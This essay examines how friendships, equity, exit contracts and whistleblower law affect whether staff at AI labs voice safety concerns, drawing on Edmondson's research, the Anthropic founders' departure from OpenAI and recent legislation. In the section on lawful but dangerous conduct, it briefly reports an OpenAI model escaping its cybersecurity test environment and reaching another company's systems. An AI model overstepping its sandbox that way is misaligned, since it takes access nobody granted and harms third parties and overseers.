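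*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of Edmondson's 1996 paper, describes a study of eight units picked at random from two city teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators reviewed patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, counting errors that had harmed a patient or could have. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied. Units whose staff thought better of their nurse manager's coaching tended to have more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Error rates had the same correlation with the quality of relationships in the unit.

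Friendlier units still had more detected errors after Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were. Edmondson also separated the errors by how they had come to light. Errors that investigators knew about only because somebody volunteered them had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that also turned up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, too low to distinguish from chance with eight units. If the well-led units had simply been more careless, the correlation for errors in the charts should have been stronger. It is more likely that their staff were more willing to report mistakes.

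A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, spent time in each unit and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear outlier. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse there said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old" after an error. Managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

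The study has weaknesses. Nobody knows how many errors each unit actually made, so staff's willingness to report them is an inference. Edmondson's direct survey measure of that willingness correlated with the error rate at only 0.55, which was not statistically significant. With eight units, she also could not separate the effects of good relationships and good managers, since units that had one tended to have the other.

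In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, meaning that colleagues won't embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. Teams with more of it did more to seek feedback and discuss errors. But she warned that psychological safety is different from cohesion, which can make people less willing to disagree. A team of close friends might therefore have less psychological safety than a team of polite near-strangers.

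At an AI lab, these findings probably apply best to ordinary mistakes. An engineer who finds that she ran a safety test on the wrong version of a model is in much the same position as a nurse who hung the wrong bag of medicine, because everyone agrees it was an error and wants to fix it. One nurse told Edmondson that the drugs were so toxic that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". Staff who believe that AI could kill everyone should be able to take the same attitude to their own mistakes. A researcher who argues that her lab should stop training larger models is roughly like a nurse who says that her hospital should close, and it is much less clear that a nurse who felt free to report a drug error would have felt free to say that.

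The hospital results also suggest that a lab may not be open or closed as a whole. Edmondson found large differences between units of the same hospital, and she thought each group of about 4 to 20 people had its own climate. A lab with thousands of staff could therefore have some teams that argue openly and others whose members are afraid to.

### What friends say to each other

Few studies have measured friendship and speaking up at work together, and the most relevant ones have mixed results. According to Edmondson, a 1990 study by Lawrence Sanna and Lance Shotland found that familiarity can make group members less likely to conform or to hold back unusual information. In 1997 Karen Jehn and Priti Shah compared 53 groups of three students, some of friends and others of acquaintances. The friends did better on a decision-making task because they were more committed and cooperative. Groups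 that criticized their own ideas also made better decisions, so friendliness and criticism seem compatible, at least in a short experiment.

Interviews with employees are less encouraging. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people in several industries, and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Most often, they said they kept quiet because others would see them negatively, which would damage relationships they valued. People with more friends at work have more such relationships to damage. An employee might therefore share small doubts with a friend but not say that the friend's project is a mistake.

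A person's position in the group also affects how much they speak up. Vijaya Venkataramani and Subrahmaniam Tangirala (2010) found that employees whose colleagues relied on them to get work done spoke up more, largely because they had more influence. This suggests that a lab's early staff will speak up more readily than its recent hires, regardless of either group's views on safety.

### Loyalty and the threat to leave

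Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) makes a more general argument for attachment. He observed that when an organization starts to go wrong, the people who notice first and care most often have the best alternatives. If they leave at once, the organization loses its sharpest critics while it could still change course. Loyalty keeps them there longer, which gives them time to push for change from within. A safety researcher who likes her colleagues may spend a year trying to change a policy that would have made someone there only for the pay quit in a week.

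But Hirschman thought that speaking up works best when the critic might leave. Leaders can ignore a researcher who complains every month if they know she will never go. Loyalty therefore helps only if she is reluctant to leave but still able to.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit* works through this argument mathematically and finds that loyalty leaves members worse off if it only makes leaving harder, because leaders can then concede less. Members may be better off if loyalty makes objecting easier. Suppose a policy bothers a researcher so much that leaders would need to offer her a concession worth 10 points to keep her. If she would lose friendships worth 6 points by leaving, they need to offer only 4. But if those friends help her draft the objection and back her in the meeting, she will object more often, and leaders will have to bargain with her more often.

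*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to Hirschman written fifty years after his book, argues that leaders respond to unhappy members when leaving is either easy or impossible, and respond less when it is hard but possible. AI researchers would seem to find leaving easy, since several labs want to hire them, but a shared home and a circle of friends at work could make it harder.

If six of the researcher's friends would leave with her, she would no longer lose those friendships by quitting, and the company would lose seven people instead of one. In a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman noted that the burden of speaking up can sometimes turn into a benefit, because people may find taking part rewarding in itself. That is much easier to imagine among friends than for someone writing memos alone.

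### The group that left OpenAI

The founding of Anthropic is the best example of friends leaving an AI lab together. Most accounts list seven founders, all from OpenAI: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the years before the split from interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. In their article, republished by To Vima in 2026, they report that nearly a dozen others left with the Amodei siblings.

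Some of the friendships were between people who later took opposite sides. Greg Brockman had met Daniela when they worked at the payments company Stripe, and in 2016 he often visited the group house where she lived with her brother Dario and Holden Karnofsky. One day the three men argued there about whether to tell the public how powerful AI might become. Brockman wanted to inform all Americans. Dario thought it better to tell the government first about sensitive matters, such as the speed of progress. Dario joined OpenAI that year, and Brockman later recruited Daniela.

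Dario objected to much that happened inside the company. In 2017 he was horrified when it dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, one of whom later co-founded Anthropic. That autumn Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Dario thought this was close to treason and considered quitting, but he stayed. In 2018 he told Sam Altman that he would stay only if Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman agreed. Dario then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job, and Dario thought this conflicted with the promise.

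The siblings won at least one fight by threatening a form of exit. Brockman wanted to join the project that produced OpenAI's GPT language models. Daniela, who was leading it with the researcher Alec Radford, told him he couldn't, and when Altman pressed her, she offered to step down as its head rather than accept him. Altman backed away. Hirschman expected voice to work this way, although the dispute was over who would work on the project rather than whether it was safe. Friends can evidently also enlist a colleague who would rather stay out of a dispute. At a staff meeting, Dario brought up Radford's reluctance to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified, and felt that the executives were using his preferences in a proxy war.

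OpenAI also tried to limit Dario's criticism. When Altman promoted Dario in November 2019, he told the board that Dario had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". At a meeting a few months later, Altman accused Dario and Daniela of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. Even if they had done this, it would have been a fairly ordinary use of allies, since several employees can persuade a board more easily than one can. But Daniela's husband sat on that board, and Hagey and Jin report that colleagues called Dario's circle "the pandas". People can easily mistake an objection from such a close group for a plot, even when the objection is correct.

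Karen Hao's chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025) describes the disagreement over safety. Dario believed AI could devastate civilization and thought OpenAI's other executives did not take this seriously enough. He also objected to Altman's lack of openness about a deal with Microsoft and to what he saw as Altman's habit of telling people whatever would win their agreement. Dario thought the head of an AI company could endanger humanity by behaving this way. Former employees gave Nolan a similar account, though some added that personal conflict between the two men had contributed.

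In late 2020, a group formed around Dario to start a company. Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario replied that he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Daniela led the negotiations over the group's departure.

Prior ties made this much easier. People planning to leave a company together have to discuss it before they resign, when any one of them could tell the boss, so they have to trust each other with their careers. The Amodeis had known each other all their lives. In a filmed conversation that Anthropic published, Kaplan, a former physics professor, says he went into AI partly because he was bored and "wanted to hang out with more of my friends". He was being flippant, but wanting to work with friends is a believable reason to join or leave a project.

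Dario's history also fits the idea that allies made the difference. He considered quitting in 2017, when he would have left alone, and quit in 2020, when others would leave with him. But other things had changed by 2020 too. His team had built GPT-3, and he could expect investors to fund him.

### What outsiders learned

The public learned almost nothing about these disputes at the time. When OpenAI announced the departure in December 2020, Altman thanked Dario, wished him and his co-founders well in "their new project" and said he looked forward to working with them. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum post that linked to the announcement, asked whether anyone knew what the project was.

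Dario gave his reasons more bluntly once he was running a rival company. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure* quotes him as saying that it doesn't work to serve under someone "whose motivations are not sincere". He said OpenAI's leaders had made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases, even though he had led the GPT-3 project. In June 2026, according to Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have*, he said there was little point in arguing with people whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust. Hagey and Jin first published many of the details more than five years after the group left.

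The case supports part of the argument. Close ties helped these people to object and then to leave, but they did not lead to disclosure and may have made it less likely. Someone who resigns alone over safety can do little except explain why she left. A group that resigns to found a company can hope to act on its concerns, but it also needs investors, recruits and a tolerable relationship with its former employer. If the founders had told the public in 2021 that OpenAI's leaders could not be trusted with a dangerous technology, people would have asked why the founders were building the same technology.

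Their departure also left OpenAI with fewer critics. In one version of Asch's experiment, the truthful partner left the room partway through. Participants then made more mistakes, though fewer than when the partner stayed and joined the majority. People who shared the founders' worries and remained at OpenAI had similarly lost their most senior allies. Hao writes that the growing AI safety community supplied new staff to both companies, but a new recruit has less influence than a research director.

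### Arguing at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left one company because argument had failed, so they might be expected to value argument at their own. The Transcript Desk's *Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic* lists a segment headed "Choosing Co-Founders You Can Fight With" in a talk she gave at Stanford's business school. In an earlier Stanford appearance, she joked that seven co-founders had more room for a family feud than two siblings did. Stanford eCorner's *Helpful, Honest, Harmless AI* (2024) records her saying that she and Dario get along because each is very clear about who owns which part of the work.

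These remarks concern arguments among founders, who are close to equals and hard to fire. Clear ownership probably prevents quarrels, but it can also give people a reason not to comment on each other's areas. Ivan Vendrov's experience is better evidence about ordinary staff. He kept quiet even though he thought the leadership welcomed criticism.

### Friends outside the lab

An employee can avoid some of these difficulties by taking her doubts to a friend who works elsewhere. The friend doesn't own her company's shares, won't have to work late if the release slips, and has no reason to feel accused.

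Confidentiality limits how much an outsider can help a worried employee. She can tell him that she has lost faith in her managers, but she usually can't tell him what the model did in last week's test. He can help her decide what she is willing to put up with, but only a colleague can check whether the danger is real, so she probably needs to talk to both.

Outside contacts also make it easier for a staff member to leave, which, on Hirschman's argument, makes her objections inside the lab more credible. The sociologist Mark Granovetter reported in 1973 that among people who had found a job through a contact, more than four fifths had seen that contact only occasionally or rarely. Close friends tend to know about the same openings.

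But a friend at another organization may still belong to the same circle. Hao writes that effective altruists in Silicon Valley in the early 2020s largely worked, lived, partied and went on dates with one another. Such a friend would have shared the employer's assumptions, though not its interest, and one at a rival lab would have had an interest of his own. Now that some prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, its staff can more easily find friends who disagree with the company, though not necessarily friends who will listen calmly.

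In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, a 2024 post, Holden Karnofsky wrote that one reason he was joining the foreign policy institute was its network, which was "well outside my usual network" and included people who took the international risks of AI seriously. He left soon afterward to join Anthropic.

### Carlsmith's precautions

Before joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed these problems publicly in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He wrote that the technology Anthropic is building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He showed the essay to both employers' communications staff before publishing it. Anthropic hired him anyway, which is decent evidence that it tolerates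 some public criticism, at least from a well-known writer who voices it when he joins.

As a precaution, he agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely, including about AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, but that he would need its approval to publish anything about his work there. He would keep the communications staff informally updated on his writing plans. He had already set out many of his views publicly, so that he and others could notice if those views changed, and he intended to stay in touch with people who held a variety of opinions. He also meant to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he would be comfortable if he left or the shares lost their value.

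In Hirschman's terms, Carlsmith was keeping exit easy for himself. He was less sure what to do about his colleagues. He mentions concerns that gathering so many safety-minded people at one company encourages groupthink and makes them less willing to criticize it, and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on adding to the problem. He also expects that informal social pressure could affect what he writes. His only real remedy is to treat being unable to write as much as he wants as a strong reason to leave. This is a sensible rule, but he can apply it only if he notices the pressure, and he wrote the essay before his first day. A junior engineer might also struggle to get the same terms.

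A commenter on LessWrong's copy of Carlsmith's essay, who holds Anthropic shares, listed things that might bias his own judgment, including his social environment, his secure and prestigious job, the pleasure of being in the know and a wish not to hurt people's feelings. He was sure that the value of his shares accounted for only a "tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure, though he accepted that readers might not believe him.

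## The case that money, contracts and law matter more

Many people think money, contracts and weak legal protection explain most of the silence at AI labs, though the shareholder who said that money hardly affected his judgment may be right about himself. On this view, an employee with no friends at work would keep quiet for much the same reasons as one who lives with three colleagues. Both own shares that could lose value in a scandal, and both have promised to keep the company's secrets. If either breaks that promise, the law may not protect her, and the people she tells may do nothing.

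Evidence for this view is easier to find than evidence about friendship, because anyone can read a statute or a leaked contract but few outsiders can see who is close to whom at a lab. Contracts may therefore look more important than they are.

Shares affect a critic differently depending on whether she owns them yet and whether she can sell them. Suppose a lab promises a researcher $4 million in shares over four years. If she quits after one year, she loses the $3 million that hasn't vested whatever she says afterward, so those shares give her a reason to stay but no reason to keep quiet once she has left. She owns the other $1 million in shares, but while the lab is private, she can usually sell them only when it arranges a sale. If the lab can cancel her shares or exclude her from the sale, it can pressure her to keep quiet for years after she leaves.

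Many labs also make new staff wait before any shares vest. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his had vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI ended its six-month wait in December 2025. A new hire there can now leave within six months with some vested shares, but she also has shares to lose sooner.

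### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed an agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign. According to Christian's summary, *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company*, they had to promise not to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, and they couldn't admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested shares.

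A few days later Kelsey Piper of Vox (2024) published more details from hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Departing staff had 60 days to sign a general release giving up legal claims against the company, or they would lose their vested shares.

In two cases that Piper reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days, which is very little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to give up what could be millions of dollars. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

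One former employee consulted a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him he could not take part in future sales. Because OpenAI was private, those sales might have been his only way to turn the shares into money for years. The incorporation papers for the company that held the shares gave OpenAI sole discretion over who could sell. They also let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed. Piper writes that most former employees gave in.

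Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders, refused to sign. In a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c, he estimated that the shares would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the shares' value at nearly $2 million. If both figures are right, the family expected to be left with at most about $350,000.

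Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to be able to criticize OpenAI in future, but wasn't sure yet what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so his refusal left him free to give his opinion of the company but not to reveal its secrets.

The day after Vox's first report, Sam Altman apologized. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then found his signature on the incorporation papers, dated April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

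On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was also freeing most of them from the ban on criticism, except where each side had promised not to criticize the other. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but Piper noted that OpenAI had not yet promised to let its critics take part in share sales.

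At least one anonymous whistleblower also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* described a July 1, 2024, follow-up letter asking the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. According to Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*, a summary of Reuters' reporting, the letter alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and asked for a fine for each improper agreement.

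Senator Chuck Grassley followed up with a letter asking Altman how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had let them (Grassley, 2024). An employee who has to ask her employer for permission to report it loses most of the benefit of a confidential report, because the request reveals her intention.

### Silence before and after leaving

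OpenAI's exit terms applied regardless of how many friends someone had at the company, and they are enough on their own to explain why a former employee said nothing. They explain much less about the silence of people who still worked there. Piper's sources said the first report caused a firestorm inside the company, which suggests that many current staff hadn't known about the terms. Those staff can't have kept quiet for fear of a clause they had never heard of, although they may well have been thinking of their jobs or their unvested shares.

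The company's reversal is also a rough test of whether the ban on criticism was the main thing keeping former staff quiet. If it was, many of them should have spoken once it was gone. Twelve days after the reversal, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, which Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized for its lack of detail. Eleven is a small number for a company that had about 770 employees the previous autumn. But the signatories said that broad confidentiality agreements still prevented them from voicing their concerns, and other former staff may have had none. The test would have been much better if OpenAI had also lifted the confidentiality terms.

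Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, on milder terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested shares, was removing them, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone with a safety concern. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could say they had signed one. A former employee who read hers cautiously might have kept it secret unnecessarily. Much less is public about the exit terms at xAI and Meta.

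Some people speak out even when they have a lot of money at stake. In July 2026 Andrew Ho, who had just left OpenAI, publicly told his former colleagues that AI labs were overvalued and that they should sell shares while they could. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares that he was not yet allowed to sell, which he called a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He was warning about prices rather than safety, and the publicity may have helped the company he was starting, which would sell data to the labs. Kokotajlo is the better example, because he expected to lose much more and had no business to promote.

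### What discouraged 30 whistleblowers

Money and law matter more than social ties only if they stop more people from reporting. Beri and Baker recorded what had discouraged each of 30 well-known whistleblowers. Social consequences discouraged between 47% and 77% of them, fear of retaliation between 43% and 83%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report between 40% and 83%.

The ranges are wide because Beri and Baker often couldn't tell whether a factor had discouraged someone. They found that social costs had discouraged 14 of the 30 people and had not discouraged seven, but they couldn't say confidently for the other nine. The share discouraged by social costs is therefore between 47% and 77% (23 of 30), depending on how many of those nine they discouraged. Journalists usually ask whistleblowers why they came forward, and there is less on record about what nearly stopped them.

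Without the unclear cases, the figures are 67% for social costs, 72% for retaliation and 71% for doubt that anyone would act. Each figure is based on around 20 cases, so the differences between them amount to about one person. The study therefore gives no reason to rank either retaliation or social costs above the other.

The categories also don't separate out friendship. Beri and Baker counted a social cost when someone stood to lose status, for example because the people around her strongly disapproved of whistleblowing. Someone who expected to keep her reputation but lose her best friend might not have been counted. Retaliation was also partly social. Its most common form was harassment, which included hostility at work and occurred in 27% to 37% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% for unjust dismissal. An employment lawyer can help with a dismissal but can't do much about colleagues who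 stop talking to her client.

A sample of only people who reported wrongdoing can't show what stops others from reporting it. Suppose 50 employees discover wrongdoing that involves a friend and 100 discover wrongdoing that doesn't. If friendship makes no difference and 40% of each group report, there will be 20 whistleblowers with a friend involved and 40 without. Now suppose each group has 100 employees, and friendship halves the chance of reporting, from 40% to 20%. The result is again 20 and 40, so a researcher who studied only the whistleblowers couldn't tell the two cases apart. The same problem applies to money and legal threats, and a threat that silenced everyone who faced it would not appear in the data at all.

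Beri and Baker expect whistleblowers in AI to lose more than those in most other industries, partly because they may be giving up very lucrative careers. They cite Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They also think the industry is tight-knit enough for the social consequences to be serious, and cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's description of a small circle in San Francisco who work on AI all day and see each other on weekends. Altman and Aschenbrenner were both giving insiders' impressions, and Altman was complaining about a competitor.

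Beri and Baker's main remedy is to pay whistleblowers. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers might need more. Only four people in their sample had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the cases provide little evidence about how well rewards work. Beri and Baker rely instead on a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more willing to report.

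Rewards wouldn't remove employees' doubt that anyone will act on a report. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people. Those figures don't give a success rate, because many of the tips were presumably worthless and awards often come years after a tip. Still, a researcher deciding whether to risk her career may not find them encouraging.

### Conduct that is dangerous but lawful

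Most American whistleblower laws protect private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of lawbreaking. Much of what worries AI lab staff is legal, so employees who speak up about it may have no protection.

Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government agency. A federal law protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, raised the same gap at a Senate hearing in September 2024, according to Untold Mag.

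California has gone furthest toward closing it. The state's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier labs from using a contract or policy to stop an employee from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals one. The rule covers only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at the company or an authorized investigator, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). It doesn't cover reports to journalists, who have received many of the known disclosures about AI labs.

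Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A researcher who thinks her lab rushed its tests would need grounds to believe that the result could be that bad. If she thinks it could hurt 20 people, and the lab has broken no law, SB 53 doesn't help her.

SB 53 also leaves out most people who work at a lab. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who hears about a problem from her housemate probably doesn't qualify, even though such information can travel through friendships. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among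 the changes.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the act. An employee who reveals that her lab concealed a serious incident involving one of its most powerful models should be covered, because the act requires companies to report such incidents. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on her report or the public is in imminent danger. But it covers breaches of EU law, and a pure safety concern may fall outside it. Inhumain's *AI Whistleblower Protection*, a guide on a little-known website, notes this limit but calls the European rules the strongest available anywhere. The rules would probably also be of little use to someone employed in San Francisco.

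The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would do more than any other bill to close the gap. It would protect people at private AI companies who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or to national security, even if nobody had broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both were still proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the amendment had the better chance of reaching a vote. Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December and often drops amendments before then.

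Even under a good law, an employee would still have to prove why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a colleague with doubts of her own might stay quiet rather than risk her job.

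### Reporting without a friend's help

A worried employee without a friend to confide in can use a formal channel. SB 53 requires large frontier labs to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, according to a digest of the bill on Plural Policy. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline in 2024. But how well an internal channel works depends on who reads the reports, and at a lab where senior staff are close, the readers may be friends of the person she is reporting.

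Being able to read the rules in private also helps a potential whistleblower. In *Call on AI Companies*, a coalition of whistleblowing and AI organizations asked labs to publish their internal whistleblowing policies and data on how well they work. Someone who has to ask a manager for the policy, or open it on a work laptop, may reveal that she is thinking of using it. Figures on how many people had used the channel, and what happened to them, would also help employees judge whether anyone will act on a report, which many doubt.

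Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024, runs a channel for people who don't want to be the first to come forward. An employee deposits a report in what Psst calls a digital safe and labels it with the company's name and a type of issue, such as "AI safety". The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* explains the tools a Harvard team built for Psst. The software encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and stores them on independent servers. The servers release the fragments only after enough reports about the same issue at the same company have arrived, and nobody at Psst can read the report before then.

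Psst also has to confirm that a report comes from a real employee, without learning which one. In one of the Harvard team's methods, the employee sends an email from her work address containing a unique code disguised as a grocery list, so that it looks ordinary to a manager. Company email servers automatically attach a digital signature to outgoing messages, so the system can verify that the email came from the company.

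A matching system could help with pluralistic ignorance, where people don't realize that their colleagues share their views. Suppose six people privately oppose a release, but each will object only if three others do. If the system keeps reports sealed until four have been filed, each person can file one at little risk without having to guess what the others think.

Psst works much less well for a secret that few people know. Suppose the safe opens after two reports, and each person who knows about a problem has a one in five chance of depositing one. If 20 people know and decide independently, the chance of at least two reports is about 93%. If five people know, it is about 26%, and if only one knows, any report she deposits stays locked. Broad labels can also match unrelated complaints, and narrow ones might fail to match related complaints. Psst also can't replace a colleague who tells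 a worried researcher that she has misread a graph.

Psst had only five employees in 2025, along with a network of lawyers who work for free or for a share of any award, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*. SecureDrop connects anonymous sources with journalists, and The Signals Network provides legal support, housing and mental health care. An employee who found her landlord, lawyer and closest friends through the lab might need several of these services at once.

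Some evidence suggests that AI insiders prefer anonymity. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has documented 16 anonymous cases and six named ones at AI and large technology companies. But anonymity protects people from both employers and friends, so the count doesn't show which worried them more.

### Friends who own the same shares

People who think ties matter can fairly reply that money and friendship often push in the same direction. Suppose a researcher and nine friends each own $10 million of their lab's shares, and she knows something that would lower the price by 1%. Disclosing it would cost her $100,000, which she may be willing to lose. But it would also cost her friends $900,000 between them, and they didn't choose that. If she had no friends at the company, that $900,000 loss would fall on strangers. Money and friendship may also have pushed in the same direction in November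 2023, when a share sale seemed to depend on Altman's return.

Contracts can also affect dissent through friendships. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff to reveal that it existed, so they couldn't tell a friend why they had stopped criticizing the company. The friend might reasonably have concluded that they had nothing to criticize. If she still worked there, their silence would have made her own doubts look less credible.

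Friends can also make up for some of what a critic loses. In the LessWrong discussion, simeon_c offered to try to raise money to replace part of what Kokotajlo had given up. Another commenter thought donors should fund a legal challenge instead, since a court victory would protect everyone who had left. A third argued that people who sign non-disparagement agreements with major AI labs should not hold leadership positions in AI safety. In that circle, someone who took the money could therefore lose the respect of her peers. The comments came after Kokotajlo had made his decision, so they can't have caused it, but they might encourage others to make the same choice.

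The law can also affect friendships. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that a ban on retaliation is also a strong social signal that governments value whistleblowing. If so, some colleagues might become less inclined to treat a report as a betrayal, although the law can't require them to stay friends with the person who made it.

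## Whether reporting depends on who did the wrong

A colleague is most likely to treat a report as a betrayal when it is about him, and he may offer to help with a report about someone he dislikes in another building. People who think close ties keep lab staff quiet usually imagine an employee who would have to report a friend, while those who think ties help usually imagine her friends backing her against somebody else. Both may be right about the case they imagine, so the remaining question is whether close ties reduce reporting in general or only the reporting of friends.

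Psychologists have often studied what people would do about a friend's crime, nearly always by asking them to imagine one. Far fewer researchers have compared how people who witnessed real wrongdoing at work responded when the wrongdoer was a friend and when it was an outsider. The best such study, of US federal employees, found that members of close groups were less likely to report each other and more likely to report everyone else.

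### Lying to a police officer

*Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2020) reports ten studies with 2,847 people. Warren (2019) describes the first in *When people close to us behave immorally, we are inclined to protect them*. Participants named nine people they knew, from a distant acquaintance, such as a postal worker, to a romantic partner. They imagined seeing each person commit a crime as minor as illegally downloading a file or as serious as burglary. They then imagined a police officer asking what they had seen, and said whether they would tell the truth or claim to know nothing.

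Participants were more willing to lie for people they were close to, and the difference was largest for the most serious crimes. The pattern was the same for sexual harassment, ranging from whistling at someone to groping.

Walter Sowden, one of the researchers, wrote for SPSP, a society of psychologists, that the team had considered two explanations. People might think a crime is less bad when a friend commits it, or they might think it just as bad but have a personal stake in protecting him. The answers supported the second. Participants generally rated a crime as equally immoral whoever committed it, but they thought lying for a friend served their own interest as well as his. They also said they would deal with him themselves. If lab staff are similar, a researcher who covers for a friend may know he did wrong, so training that only teaches her to recognize misconduct would do little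 to make her report it.

In *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024) counted more than 25 experiments of this kind, with nearly 9,000 participants, all in the United States. The effect was largest for severe wrongs, at 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person thinking about someone close was more protective than roughly 82% of those thinking about someone distant.

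Baldwin and colleagues then compared 361 American and 336 Japanese participants, who rated how likely they were to protect an offender on a scale from 1 to 6, with 6 meaning very likely. Americans averaged 3.45 when the offender was someone distant and 4.51 when it was someone close to them. The Japanese averages were 3.15 and 3.56. Both groups favored people they were close to, but the Japanese did so less and worried more about harm to others. Many AI researchers in San Francisco grew up outside the United States, so the American figures may not describe them well.

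The team also tested whether stating a norm could change people's answers. They asked 941 Americans to imagine visiting a human colony on a fictional planet. Some read that colonists consider their own and their friends' best interests when making decisions, and others read that colonists consider the interests of the entire colony. Participants who read the second norm were less protective by 0.36 points on the six-point scale, and the difference was about the same for close and distant offenders. This is some evidence that an organization can make its staff less protective by telling them whose interests come first, but the effect is small compared with the gap of about one point between Americans' answers for close and distant people.

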